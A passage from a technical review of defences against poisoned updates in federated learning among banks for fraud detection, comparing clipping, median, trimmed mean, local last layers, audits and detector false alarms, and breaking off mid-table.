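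*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) also identifies a theoretical problem with a fixed limit. The usual guarantee limits a robust rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the honest updates' mean squared scatter. If all the honest banks send the same update, the scatter is zero and the rule must return exactly that update. But if the update is longer than the limit $C$, clipping shortens it, so the guarantee fails for every value of $\kappa$.

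Their solution is to set the limit anew in each round. If the coordinator allows for $f$ bad participants, it takes the $k$ longest updates, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

and shrinks them to the length of the next longest. With five banks and $f=1$, $k$ is 1, so the attacker E's update shrinks from 2.83 to 1.61, the length of D's. The coordinator then applies a robust rule to the result. Clipping in this way raises that rule's $\kappa$ by at most $2f/(n-2f)$. FLAME and *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) instead use the median length in each round as the limit.

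Allouah and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive clipping limits on a handwritten-digit task, with three attackers and ten honest participants whose data differed greatly. The fixed limit worked well when the attackers reversed the signs of their updates but failed completely when they flipped labels. The adaptive limit helped against both attacks. This is a serious drawback of fixed clipping for banks, where an employee could easily flip labels.

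### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinator can also combine the updates one number at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two ways of doing this. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each number $k$. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values, a share $\beta$ at each end, and averages the set $U_k$ of values that remain:

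$$g_k^{\text{median}} = \text{median}\{\Delta_{1,k},\dots,\Delta_{n,k}\}, \qquad g_k^{\text{trimmed}} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

For the five banks in the earlier example, the honest average is (0.80, 1.15). The last two columns below give the values E could produce by sending anything it likes.

| Rule | Combined update | E's range, first number | E's range, second number |
|---|---|---|---|
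| Plain average | (0.24, 0.52) | unlimited | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | (0.70, 1.00) | 0.70 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.23 |
| Median | (0.90, 1.00) | 0.90 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.10 |

If fewer than half the participants are bad, every number in the median lies within the range of the honest values. The same holds for the trimmed mean if the coordinator removes at least as many values at each end as there are bad participants. The coordinator needs no threshold for suspicion because it doesn't have to accuse anyone. Such a guarantee is useful because, as Yin and colleagues note, moderate bad values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm.

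A guarantee against attack isn't enough, since a coordinator that always returned zero would be immune to attack and learn nothing. Yin and colleagues therefore also worked out how accurate the trained model can be. For $n$ participants with $N$ records each and a share $\alpha$ of bad participants, the trimmed mean's error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

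for strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum. No method can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The median has an extra term, $1/N$. With one bad bank in five and 200,000 payments at each bank, the two terms are about 0.00045 and 0.001, so the attacker raises this bound by less than half.

However, the proof assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, and it makes assumptions about how individual numbers in the updates vary. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under weaker assumptions, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of model parameters. For a model with 10,000 parameters, that could make the error 100 times the best achievable.

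A more practical weakness of the median and trimmed mean is that they can discard what one bank has learned about rare fraud. Suppose one number in the model controls how it treats dormant accounts. Four banks have never seen dormant-account fraud and send 0, while the fifth has seen it and sends 1. The plain average is 0.2, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the other banks learn nothing from the fifth. Both results would also be 0 if the fifth bank were an attacker sending −1, so the two rules remove useful knowledge in the same way they remove an attack. Clipping with a limit of 1 would keep both the useful knowledge and the attack.

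A bank may never find out that the coordinator discarded its knowledge, because neither rule produces an alert that the bank could dispute. This weakens the claim that limiting influence is fairer to unusual banks than detection is.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, think the two rules are sufficient if the coordinator first makes the updates more alike. The coordinator records the largest and smallest value of each number, finds the update farthest from both extremes, and adds several copies of it before taking the median or trimmed mean. They report better protection than existing methods on six datasets against twelve attacks. On the five banks, however, the coordinator would copy D's update. With two copies, the median moves from (0.90, 1.00) to (0.20, 1.10), which is much farther from the honest average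 of (0.80, 1.15). An example with only two numbers per update is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that copying one bank's update can give an unusual bank too much influence.

### What no combination rule can do

When banks' data differ, some error is unavoidable. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. The honest updates' mean squared distance from their average is at most $G^2$ plus $B^2$ times the squared length of that average. They proved that a method can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

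$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. If $B^2$ is 1, fewer than a third of participants can be bad. If it is 3, the share must be below a fifth, so a federation of five banks has no guarantee against even one attacker.

The proof uses two groups of $f$ participants each, whose updates favour different solutions. The coordinator receives the same updates whichever group is dishonest, so any model it returns is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

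This limit applies to the median, the trimmed mean, and any detector that uses only what participants send. To get past it, the coordinator needs other information, such as clean data or an audit of a bank's records. The limit is probably the best theoretical argument for accountability.

### Keeping the last layer at the bank

The early layers of a neural network turn a payment into features, and the last layer turns those features into a fraud score. A federation can share the early layers and let each bank train its own last layer. Each bank then sets its own boundary between fraudulent and legitimate payments, and other banks' false labels can't directly change its last layer.

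*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training one clean and one backdoored model on handwritten digits and swapping layers between them. The backdoor worked every time when the last layers came from the backdoored model, but no better than chance when they came from the clean model, even if the early layers came from the backdoored one.

They then simulated 100 participants, 90% of them malicious, and measured how often the backdoor worked on the honest participants' models. FLTrust, which compares updates with a clean reference, had 100 clean examples.

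| Attack on images | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Last layers kept local |
|---|---|---|---|
| White plus sign (CIFAR-10) | 35% | 11% | 5% |
| White plus sign (CIFAR-100) | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| Green cars labelled as birds (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Rare aeroplane photographs labelled as trucks (CIFAR-10) | 84% | 85% | 47% |

These are impressive results for a defence that needs neither a clean reference nor an honest majority. But the defence did worst on the rare aeroplanes, which are the closest parallel to a rare kind of fraud. Zhang and colleagues also did not cover attacks that edit the update directly, which they left to future work. The choice of layers matters too. When participants shared twelve layers instead of eleven, the backdoor's success rate rose from 11% to 37%.

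The shared early layers can still learn the attack. Qin and colleagues plotted the features from these layers and found that most backdoored images formed a single cluster, so the protection came from the honest participants' own last layers. They suggest resetting the last layer after ordinary federated training and retraining it on each participant's own data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this cut the success rate of one backdoor from 76.5% to 6.4% in a small network, but only from 89.2% to 39.3% in a larger one.

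The main drawback for banks is likely to be that they lose shared knowledge about fraud they haven't seen themselves. A bank with no examples of dormant-account fraud can't train its last layer to recognise it, unless the shared features happen to make it resemble a fraud the bank knows. In NVIDIA's simulation, the gain from federation came mainly from detecting such unseen fraud. Accuracy may also suffer in a small model, where the last layers make up a larger share. Zhang and colleagues' small digit model reached 94% accuracy, compared with 97% for plain averaging.

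Keeping the last layer local also removes evidence for detectors, because the coordinator would no longer receive the layer that FoolsGold, STAR-FL and GShield all examine. A bank could instead run the full shared model alongside a copy with a retrained last layer, and investigate payments that the two score very differently.

### Contracts, logs and audits

Unlike phones, which are anonymous and replaceable, banks are legal entities that can sign contracts and pay damages. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this makes manipulated updates from banks unlikely. An attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system, which carries criminal liability, and stay there through many rounds. Otherwise, several organisations would have to collude and risk breach of contract.

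This argument is plausible for a bank's management, but it isn't based on a test. Contracts don't bind an outside intruder, and if the allegations against the RBL Bank employees are true, the threat of prosecution didn't deter them. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoned data in a simulated federation of 50 organisations and found no effect on accuracy, even with plain averaging. But the poisoned records came from a small share of the organisations' customers, and the attack aimed to reduce overall accuracy. A single compromised bank would make up 20% of a federation of five, compared with 2% of a federation of 50, and an employee who poisoned the model to hide a mule network would barely change its overall accuracy.

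He, Lin and Montoya (2024), in *DPFedBank*, set out the most detailed policy framework for banks. It has no experiments behind it, so its value lies in the list of measures:

- Admission: each institution proves its identity with digital certificates and multi-factor authentication, and trains inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that prevents tampering with code and data.
- Internal controls: staff can reach only the data and model parameters that their role requires. The institution continuously audits access and assesses the risk from insiders.
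- Records: a blockchain stores model updates so that investigators can trace a suspicious one.
- Liability: legal agreements define each institution's responsibilities and how to settle disputes.
- Governance: representatives of the institutions decide on policy changes and handle incidents. An incident plan for a compromised server covers isolating affected systems and informing participants.

Some of these measures stop one attack but not another. A secure enclave can prevent an intruder from editing an update after training, but if an employee has already labelled a mule network's transfers as legitimate, the enclave will train on the false labels. To find them, an auditor would need to compare labels with customer complaints, closed accounts and police reports, and check who changed them. The regular third-party security audits that He and colleagues also call for would not find a false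 label, because they examine the privacy and aggregation software.

Logs also allow the coordinator to roll back the model. If an audit finds that manipulation began in round 60, the coordinator can restore the model from round 59 and train again without the poisoned data. It can't just subtract the bad updates, because every honest update after round 60 started from a poisoned model. Storage needn't be an obstacle, since 1,200 updates to a model with 50,000 numbers take up about 240 megabytes at four bytes per number. But keeping each bank's updates gives up some of the privacy that McMahan and colleagues saw in discarding them.

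The main difficulty with relying on audits is deciding when and where to start one. If the federation audits two of its twelve banks at random each year, it has a one-in-six chance of auditing the compromised one. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which combines clipping, noise and a trimmed mean, gives a compromised bank server as an example of the threat. The bank itself may not know about such a break-in, and a contractual duty to report it doesn't help until the bank finds out.

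Detection can supply the missing reason to question a particular bank. In the twelve-bank example, 10 of 1,200 updates are manipulated, so a randomly chosen update has a 0.8% chance of being bad. If the detector flags it, the chance rises to 45%, which would be a very good basis for questioning the bank but a poor one for expelling it. The framework proposed by He and colleagues also includes real-time monitoring of updates and reputation scores, so accountability seems to complement detection rather than replace it.

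### What to do with an alert

The coordinator can exclude a flagged update, reduce its weight or hold it for review. The table uses the five banks to give a rough comparison of excluding an update and reducing its weight. It shows how far the combined update is from the honest average after one round. In the last column, there is no attacker and the detector has wrongly flagged D.

| Response | E flagged (manipulated) | D flagged (honest) |
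|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.84 | 0 |
| Halve the weight | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Exclude the update | 0 | 0.25 |

In this example, excluding the update gives a smaller average error than doing nothing if more than about 23% of alerts are true. With ten manipulated rounds, the detector meets that threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate, where 45% of alerts are true, but not at a 5% rate, where 14% are. Dropping one update for one round is therefore a reasonable response to fairly weak evidence. Expelling the bank isn't, because the federation would lose everything the bank's data could contribute, a loss that distance in a single round doesn't measure.

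Halving the weight penalizes an honest bank less but leaves an attacker with half its influence. It makes most sense when the coordinator can't get a quick answer from the bank, or when one institution has the only examples of a certain type of fraud.

The coordinator holds an update for review by finishing the round without it and asking the bank whether it has changed its currency units, absorbed another bank or relabelled old payments. At the rates first assumed, this would happen about once every five rounds, which a small team could handle. If the bank gives a satisfactory explanation, the coordinator can rerun the round with the update included, or ask the bank to train again from the current model if later rounds have already finished. But the quality of the explanation depends on how well the bank knows its own systems, so if nobody there can explain the change, the next step should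 be an audit of its labels and training server.

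## Do detectors mistake honest but unusual banks for attackers?

Asking a bank to explain a strange update does little harm if it happens rarely and to a different bank each time, but the harm is much greater if the coordinator flags the same honest bank in every round or quietly discards what that bank has learned. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues in which robust methods filtered out honest participants with statistically rare data. *BOBA* (2022) found that, on three standard datasets, models trained with the median or Krum failed completely on some classes when participants held different mixes of classes.

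Later experiments on images, text and hospital records confirm the problem. The evidence from financial data is more limited. Two studies found that a robust rule lowered F1 when nobody was attacking, but neither measured which participants lost influence.

### Why unfamiliar fraud produces a large update

Training changes a model most in response to the examples it gets most wrong. If the model gives a fraudulent payment a fraud probability of $p$, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, and one training step pushes the payment's score up in proportion to $1-p$. Fraud models often use the focal loss instead, which gives less weight to examples the model already handles well. For a fraudulent payment it is

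$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

where a larger $\gamma$ discounts easy examples more. The table shows how hard one payment pushes the model, with $\gamma = 2$ for the focal loss. A minus sign means that the payment pushes the fraud score down.

| Payment | Current fraud probability | Push, usual loss | Push, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.000003 |
| Fraud of a familiar kind | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
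| Fraud of an unfamiliar kind | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Familiar fraud that an attacker has relabelled as legitimate | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.10 |

With the usual loss, an unfamiliar fraud produces a gradient about ten times as large as a familiar one does, and about 370 times as large with the focal loss, which Roth and colleagues used in their simulation of five banks. The difference is smaller over a whole round because the bank's copy of the model gets better at recognizing the new fraud as it trains. Even so, the first bank to meet a new scheme is likely to send the largest update of the round, and possibly the most useful one.

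The last two rows show why a length check can't solve this. An honest bank reporting a new fraud and an attacker hiding an old one send updates of almost the same length. The two updates point in different directions, but if the other banks have seen neither fraud, their own updates don't show which direction is right.

### A trimmed mean on card fraud

In *HEBAP-FDS*, Mohan, Charitha and Sujatha tested this on card payments. They simulated ten banks using a public dataset in which 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent, and trained a small neural network with the focal loss. They argue that robust rules throw away the updates that carry information about rare fraud because those updates are extreme, a problem they call the "robustness paradox". For each number in the model, their trimmed mean dropped the top and bottom 10% of values, which with ten banks means the highest and lowest value.

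The table gives the mean and standard deviation of F1 over ten random seeds. It also gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen legitimate payment.

| Training method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 89.2% ± 2.4 | 0.968 |
| Plain averaging | 86.2% ± 3.8 | 0.942 |
| Trimmed mean | 78.8% ± 6.2 | 0.950 |
| Average weighted by each bank's F1 on validation data | 87.1% ± 3.0 | 0.958 |
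| Last layer kept at each bank | 88.5% ± 2.1 | 0.965 |

The trimmed mean lowered F1 by 7.4 percentage points. Mohan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. That is the smallest value the usual two-sided version of their test can give with ten pairs, so the trimmed mean probably did worse with every seed. The drop looks real, but its cause is much less clear.

The AUC is a reason to doubt their explanation. If the trimmed mean had destroyed the model's ability to learn fraud, as they say, the model should have become worse at ranking frauds above legitimate payments, but it became slightly better. A model can keep its ranking and lose F1 if its scores shift, because the same cut-off then produces too many or too few alerts. In that case, a bank could recover much of the lost F1 by choosing a new cut-off on its own data.

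Another possible cause is compression. In HEBAP-FDS, each bank sends only the 20% of values with the largest magnitude, so on average only two of the ten banks send a value for any given parameter. If the trimmed-mean version also did this, and the coordinator treated missing values as zeros, trimming would have been unusually destructive. For example, if two banks send 1 and eight send nothing, the plain average is 0.2 and the trimmed mean is 0.125. If only one bank sends a value, the trimmed mean is 0. Without compression, the trimmed mean should mostly hurt detection of fraud types that only one bank has seen. If three of the ten banks have seen a type and each sends 1 while the rest send 0, trimming lowers the average only from 0.30 to 0.25.

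Mohan and colleagues don't explain how they divided the transactions among the banks, so we can't tell whether any bank was unusual. They also don't report results for each bank. The comparison with their own methods is uneven too, because the version that keeps the last layer local fine-tunes that layer for two extra passes over the data. That version's advantage over plain averaging is small (p = 0.038) and might come from the extra training.

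The experiment included no poisoned bank. The attacker in the threat model alters a payment after training to evade the finished model, which robust aggregation isn't designed to prevent. The experiment therefore measured the harm from the defence, 7.4 points, but not its benefit. A trimmed mean also doesn't flag any bank, so the result isn't direct evidence about false alerts.

Other claims in the paper go further than its evidence. Mohan and colleagues say they prove mathematically that robust methods fail on very imbalanced data, but they give no proof. They name FedProx as another method that fails, but leave it out of the results table. FedProx is also not a robust aggregation rule. It penalises a participant's local model for moving too far from the shared one, and Roth and colleagues found that it did exactly as well as plain averaging.

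The F1 scores would probably be lower in real use. Mohan and colleagues kept all 492 frauds but only 50,000 of roughly 284,000 legitimate transactions, which raised the fraud rate to about 1%. If precision and recall were both 86.2% on this sample, restoring the missing transactions would multiply the false alerts by 5.7 and reduce F1 to about 65%. By the same calculation, the trimmed mean's F1 would fall from 78.8% to about 53%, so the gap between the two scores might be wider in practice.

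### Loans, credit scores and reliability weights

In *Financial Data Analysis with Robust Federated Logistic Regression*, Yang, Krishnan and Kulkarni (2025) simulated malicious participants using four public datasets, which covered a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, loan defaults, credit scores and the status of existing loans. Most tests had 100 participants, and up to 20% of them sent false model parameters. Plain averaging did worst under attack, and the median did better than the trimmed mean on every dataset.

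Without attackers, the three rules performed almost identically on three of the datasets. The exception was loan status, which has six classes, the rarest making up 0.7% of the records. The rules also tied there when every participant had the same mix of classes. When the mixes differed, the results were:

| Rule | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
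| Median | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

The data split is a likely reason. Each participant got 100 records of every class, plus a large extra share of one class. About a sixth of the participants therefore held most of the examples of any given class, and the median reflected the other five sixths.

F1 fell while the AUC held up, as in the card-fraud experiment. A shifted cut-off could plausibly explain both results, and would be easier to fix than lost knowledge. However, the AUC can stay high even when a model no longer recognises one kind of fraud. If a model with an AUC of 0.95 lost all ability to recognise a scheme behind 5% of frauds, its AUC would fall only to about 0.93.

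Yang and colleagues didn't count how often each rule overruled an honest participant. They also left out participants whose records all, or nearly all, belong to one class, a case they describe as harder. A small bank that has confirmed no frauds since the last training run would be in that position.

Some methods reduce a participant's weight instead of trimming values. Alhasawi, Almtrf and Asad (2025), in *A Federated Approach to Scalable and Trustworthy Financial Fraud Detection*, weight each participant by the reliability of its updates. They report an F1 of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.96 on card-fraud data that differed between participants, better than plain averaging. Their abstract mentions neither malicious participants nor honest ones whose weight was unfairly reduced. The overall score could be good even if one unusual bank received a low weight.

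In earlier work, Myalil, Rajan and colleagues studied robust training for fraud detection in *Robust Collaborative Fraudulent Transaction Detection using Federated Learning* (2021). They later extended it to federations in which a minority of banks are malicious, including banks that poison only part of their data or behave honestly for part of the training. The extension's summary gives neither the number of malicious banks nor the number of honest banks excluded, so it also leaves open whether detectors mistake honest but unusual banks for attackers.

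### Who loses influence, and what it costs

Better measurements come from medicine. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight ways of combining updates on three sets of real medical records, each split along its real divisions into four to six hospitals, regions or centres. These federations are about the size of a bank federation, and their participants differ naturally. For example, one skin-lesion centre holds 53% of the training images and another holds 2%.

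Malkani measured each participant's influence on the shared model when everyone was honest, with 1 meaning an equal share. Under the median, a small Swiss hospital lost the most influence in the heart-disease data (0.49), while the largest centre lost the most in the skin-lesion data (0.48). The median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules tended to discount whichever participant's updates lay farthest from the rest, whether that participant was large or small.

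The effect on accuracy also varied. On skin lesions, the median lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the model's recall on each class) from 49.6% to 44.3%, and Krum lowered it to 23.2%. On heart disease, the median raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, so discounting an unusual participant can sometimes help. Centred clipping, which limits how far an update can lie from a common centre, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. This result is the best evidence here that a federation can limit influence without much harm to honest participants.

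A median weighted by data size copies the update of any centre that holds more than half the data. On skin lesions, this cut accuracy at the second-largest centre from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1%, although all six centres were honest. A bank federation in which one member holds most of the data could have the same problem.

Malkani also paired each attack with a run without the attacking hospital. This separates the damage done by its bad updates from the loss of its honest data, and shows how much wrongly excluding an honest hospital would harm the model. The table uses the results for plain, equally weighted averaging, in percentage points of each dataset's main score. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the probability that a participant is an attacker above which excluding it for the whole training run does more good than harm on average.

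| Suspected participant | Loss if it is honest and excluded | Damage avoided if it is attacking | Exclude if chance of guilt exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary (heart disease) | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| Largest centre (skin lesions) | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |
| Cleveland (heart disease) | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| Northeast region (breast cancer) | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |

These thresholds wouldn't apply to a bank hiding one mule network, because the participants are large and the attacks aimed to lower overall performance. But they show how much the decision to exclude depends on the participant. An alert with a 45% chance of being right, as in the twelve-bank example, would justify excluding only the Northeast region.

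*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in a kind of federated learning where participants that the model serves badly gain influence by multiplying their updates by their loss. This makes some honest updates large, much as unfamiliar fraud does. The tests used three image datasets and one of news text, with ten honest participants and four attackers in each round, and measured how often each filter rejected the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss. A filter based on update length rejected 22% to 36% of them and caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates. The paper's own filter, also called FUSE, rejected 0% to 10% of the same honest updates and caught 86% to 99.8% of malicious ones.

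FUSE checks whether a bank's update could come from training on an honest mix of classes. The coordinator uses a small set of trusted examples, 20 per class, to compute the update that each class would produce by itself. It rejects updates that are implausibly large, then those that fit worst as a weighted sum of these class updates with no negative weights. A bank with an unusual mix of frauds can therefore pass, while an update meant to make the model unlearn one kind of fraud should fit badly.

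In the earlier example, suppose the trusted data produce (1, 0) for location fraud and (0, 1) for dormant-account fraud. The update from the honest bank that sends (0, 1) fits perfectly, while half the squared length of the attacker's update, (1, −1), remains unexplained. If the trusted data contain only location fraud, none of the honest bank's update fits, but half of the attacker's still does. FUSE would then reject the honest bank first.

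FUSE also assumes that examples of a class look alike at every participant. That is doubtful for banks whose average payments differ by a factor of 70, as they did in NVIDIA's simulation. Under one attack on the news text, FUSE rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. On handwritten digits, when the coordinator allowed for four attackers but there were none, FUSE rejected honest participants instead. In the worst case, the share of honest participants' loss-based weight that remained after filtering fell from 84% to 61%. Accuracy changed little, so a coordinator that monitored only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the drop.

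### When banks send trees

All these methods treat an update as a list of numbers in a fixed order, which doesn't fit the many fraud models that use gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree might check whether an account is less than a day old, then whether the payment exceeds $10,000, and adjust the fraud score accordingly. *Federated Gradient Boosting for Financial Fraud Detection* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses these models because they outperform deep learning on fraud data in tables. Roth and colleagues chose a neural network partly because trees can't be averaged the way a network's weights can.

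*TimberStrike* (2025) describes one design in which each participant instead sends whole trees, and the server adds them to the shared collection. Measuring the distance between trees is of little use here, because two trees can use different rules and still agree on every payment's score, while a change to one threshold can send thousands of payments down a different branch. The coordinator would have to run each tree on known payments and compare the scores, and a good reference for that is again hard to find.

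In another design, which NVIDIA's toolkit supports, participants send histograms. Each bank sorts its payments into bins for every feature, such as ranges of account age, and reports two totals per bin: $G$, the sum of $p-y$ over the payments, where $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and $H$, which measures how strongly the loss curves. A group of payments then gets a score adjustment of

$$-\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

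where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps adjustments small. These totals are numbers in a fixed order, so the coordinator can compare them, but the unusual bank has the same problem as before. If one bank has 50 dormant-account frauds that the model scores at 0.01, they contribute −49.5 to its total for the dormant bin. The other banks have only legitimate payments there, and their totals are slightly positive. A median would follow them, and the next tree would treat dormant accounts as slightly safer than before.

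Histograms do allow one check that doesn't penalise unusual banks. Every payment falls into exactly one bin for each feature, so a bank's values of $G$ must add up to the same total for every feature, however unusual its customers are. Totals that disagree point to a fault or a clumsy manipulation, but flipped labels would still pass the check.

Robust methods for federated trees seem to be much less developed than those for neural networks. *FederBoost* (2020), an early system for federated boosting, left preventing poisoning to future work. *Privacy-Preserving Financial Fraud Detection*, a case study in South Korean banking, still lists the lack of robust federated boosting as an open challenge when banks join and leave.

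Park and colleagues tested four federated boosting models on a public dataset and on a private banking dataset with several kinds of fraud. Their abstract doesn't mention malicious participants or false exclusions, but two of their findings matter for detection. The models performed erratically when banks joined or dropped out, and a coordinator that excludes a bank makes it drop out. The models also had trouble with local kinds of fraud, such as card skimming at cash machines, even with no detector excluding banks. If skimming is confined to one bank's machines, that bank's trees will be the ones that look unusual.

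### What would settle the question

The missing experiment would use real records from at least five banks, without reshuffling them to create artificial differences. Each bank would take a turn as the attacker, using attacks whose timing and target the researchers know. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* provides most of the design. With five banks, three attacks and ten random seeds, the experiment would need 150 attacked runs, 50 runs with one bank left out and 10 with every bank honest. Using a small fraud model that converges within 20 rounds would keep the computation manageable.

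The attacks should include one that hides a single kind of fraud, because random noise and reversed updates are easier to spot and less useful to a criminal. The number of attackers should also vary. One in five is the obvious case for banks, but *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* assumes that a meaningful fraction of participants may be compromised. All the methods should use the same model, compression and amount of local training to avoid the main uncertainty in the HEBAP-FDS results.

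The researchers should report how often the detector flagged each bank while it was honest and how much influence that bank kept. An average across banks would hide false alarms that all fall on one of them. Measuring each bank's rate takes more rounds than a single training run provides. If a detector never flags a bank in 20 honest rounds, the bank's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 rounds without a false alarm, and more if the same quirk in the bank's data affects every round.

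Researchers should also report recall on each kind of fraud at each bank, before and after the defence, choosing a new cut-off for each model. They could then tell whether a drop in recall comes from a shifted cut-off or from the model losing knowledge of that fraud. Real labels can miss some fraud, so a bank treated as honest in the experiment may have an undiscovered mule network in its records. Researchers could reduce this problem by using payments old enough for most frauds to have been discovered.

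The South Korean group is working on federated boosting with KakaoBank, TossBank and KBank. A three-bank federation would be too small for Krum but large enough to measure how often other methods override each bank's contribution. Swift's planned second phase, on real transactions, could be large enough for Krum as well. The banks could run the attacks on copies of their training data, without affecting the systems that screen live payments.

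## Do detectors hold against attackers who imitate honest participants?

An honest bank with unusual customers can cause false alarms and also make attacks harder to detect, because the more the honest updates differ, the farther a manipulated update can lie from their average without standing out. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) points out that manipulated updates can have plausible values, distances and directions and still make the shared model worse. Most detectors work by finding outliers, so they can miss these updates.

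### What stealth costs the attacker

In the earlier five-bank example, the honest updates range from 0.2 to 1.1 on the first number and from 0.9 to 1.6 on the second. If bank E stays within both ranges, it can move the combined average at most 0.15 away from the honest average, compared with 0.84 when it sends (−2, −2). The shift can reach 0.15 mainly because honest bank D widens both ranges. Without D, both run from 0.9 to 1.1, and the largest possible shift is about 0.035.

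Shome and Eiers describe the same trade-off between stealth and damage. On this view, a detector is useful even if it never catches an attacker, because attackers must do less damage to avoid detection.

However, small shifts can add up over many rounds. Let $e_t$ be the error that the attacker has built into one part of the model by round $t$, $b$ the extra error that gets past the detector each round, and $h$ the share of existing error that honest training removes each round. In a simplified model,

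$$e_{t+1} = (1-h)\,e_t + b$$

If $b$ is 0.15 and $h$ is 0.4, the error levels off at $b/h$, or 0.375. If the honest banks have no data that would correct the error, $h$ is zero and the error reaches 3.0 after 20 rounds. An attacker hiding a kind of fraud that no other bank has seen would be close to the second case.

A backdoor weakens the trade-off further because it can succeed with little change in overall accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured this in a large benchmark. Averaged over all the defences, a simple backdoor attack lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.2% on handwritten digits and from 71.2% to 69.7% on photographs (CIFAR-10). Yet the backdoor worked on 73% of the marked digits and 74% of the marked photographs. Detectors may still catch a backdoor if the updates themselves look unusual.

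### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

The benchmark tested 15 attacks and 17 defences on the same digits and photographs, using two training procedures and participants whose data followed either the same distribution or different ones. Eight attacks aimed to ruin the model and seven to cause specific errors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the attacks aimed at ruining the model did more harm when the coordinator combined updates after every training step. They attribute this to small deviations accumulating.

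The table shows the results on digits when participants trained for several steps per round, as in federated averaging. Accuracy is the average under the eight attacks meant to ruin the model, and attack success is the average for the other seven. DnC is a defence that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates farthest along it.

| Defence | Accuracy, identical data | Accuracy, non-identical data | Attack success, identical data | Attack success, non-identical data |
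|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 56.5% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Auror | 88.2% | 70.5% | 19.1% | 68.4% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 58.5% | 55.7% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 21.0% | 13.8% |

Non-identical data accounts for some of the drop in accuracy, since average accuracy without attackers was 98.5% on identical data and 91.4% on non-identical data. Even so, only FLTrust held up well on non-identical digits, and it had the advantage of reference data from the same distribution as the participants' data, which a bank coordinator might not have. On the photographs, targeted attacks succeeded 46% of the time against FLTrust and 9% against Krum. A backdoored update can agree with a clean reference on ordinary pictures, which may explain FLTrust's weaker result.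 Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants' data differ.

Two of the attacks test imitation most directly because they keep manipulated updates within the spread of the honest ones. When the digit data was distributed identically across participants, average accuracy across the defences stayed at about 91% under both attacks. When it was not, accuracy fell to 35% under one and 25% under the other. This drop would be expected if differences between honest participants make manipulated updates harder to detect. But on the photographs, with the same training procedure, accuracy fell only from 74% to between 71% and 72%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the model.

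Imitation isn't always the attacker's best option. Random noise and reversed signs were among the three most damaging attacks overall, because several defences couldn't stop even those. The benchmark also omits detectors such as FLDetector that predict each participant's next update, so it provides little evidence on whether a participant's history would expose an imitator.

### Adding copies of a central update

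Fang and colleagues add copies of one central update before taking the median or trimmed mean. By default, they add one copy for every two participants. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the copied update is honest, the malicious share of the updates falls from 20% to 13%.

The table gives error rates when 20% of participants are malicious. The last two columns show the worst result under six attacks meant to ruin the model.

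| Data | Participants | Plain averaging, no attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | Trimmed mean with copies, worst attack |
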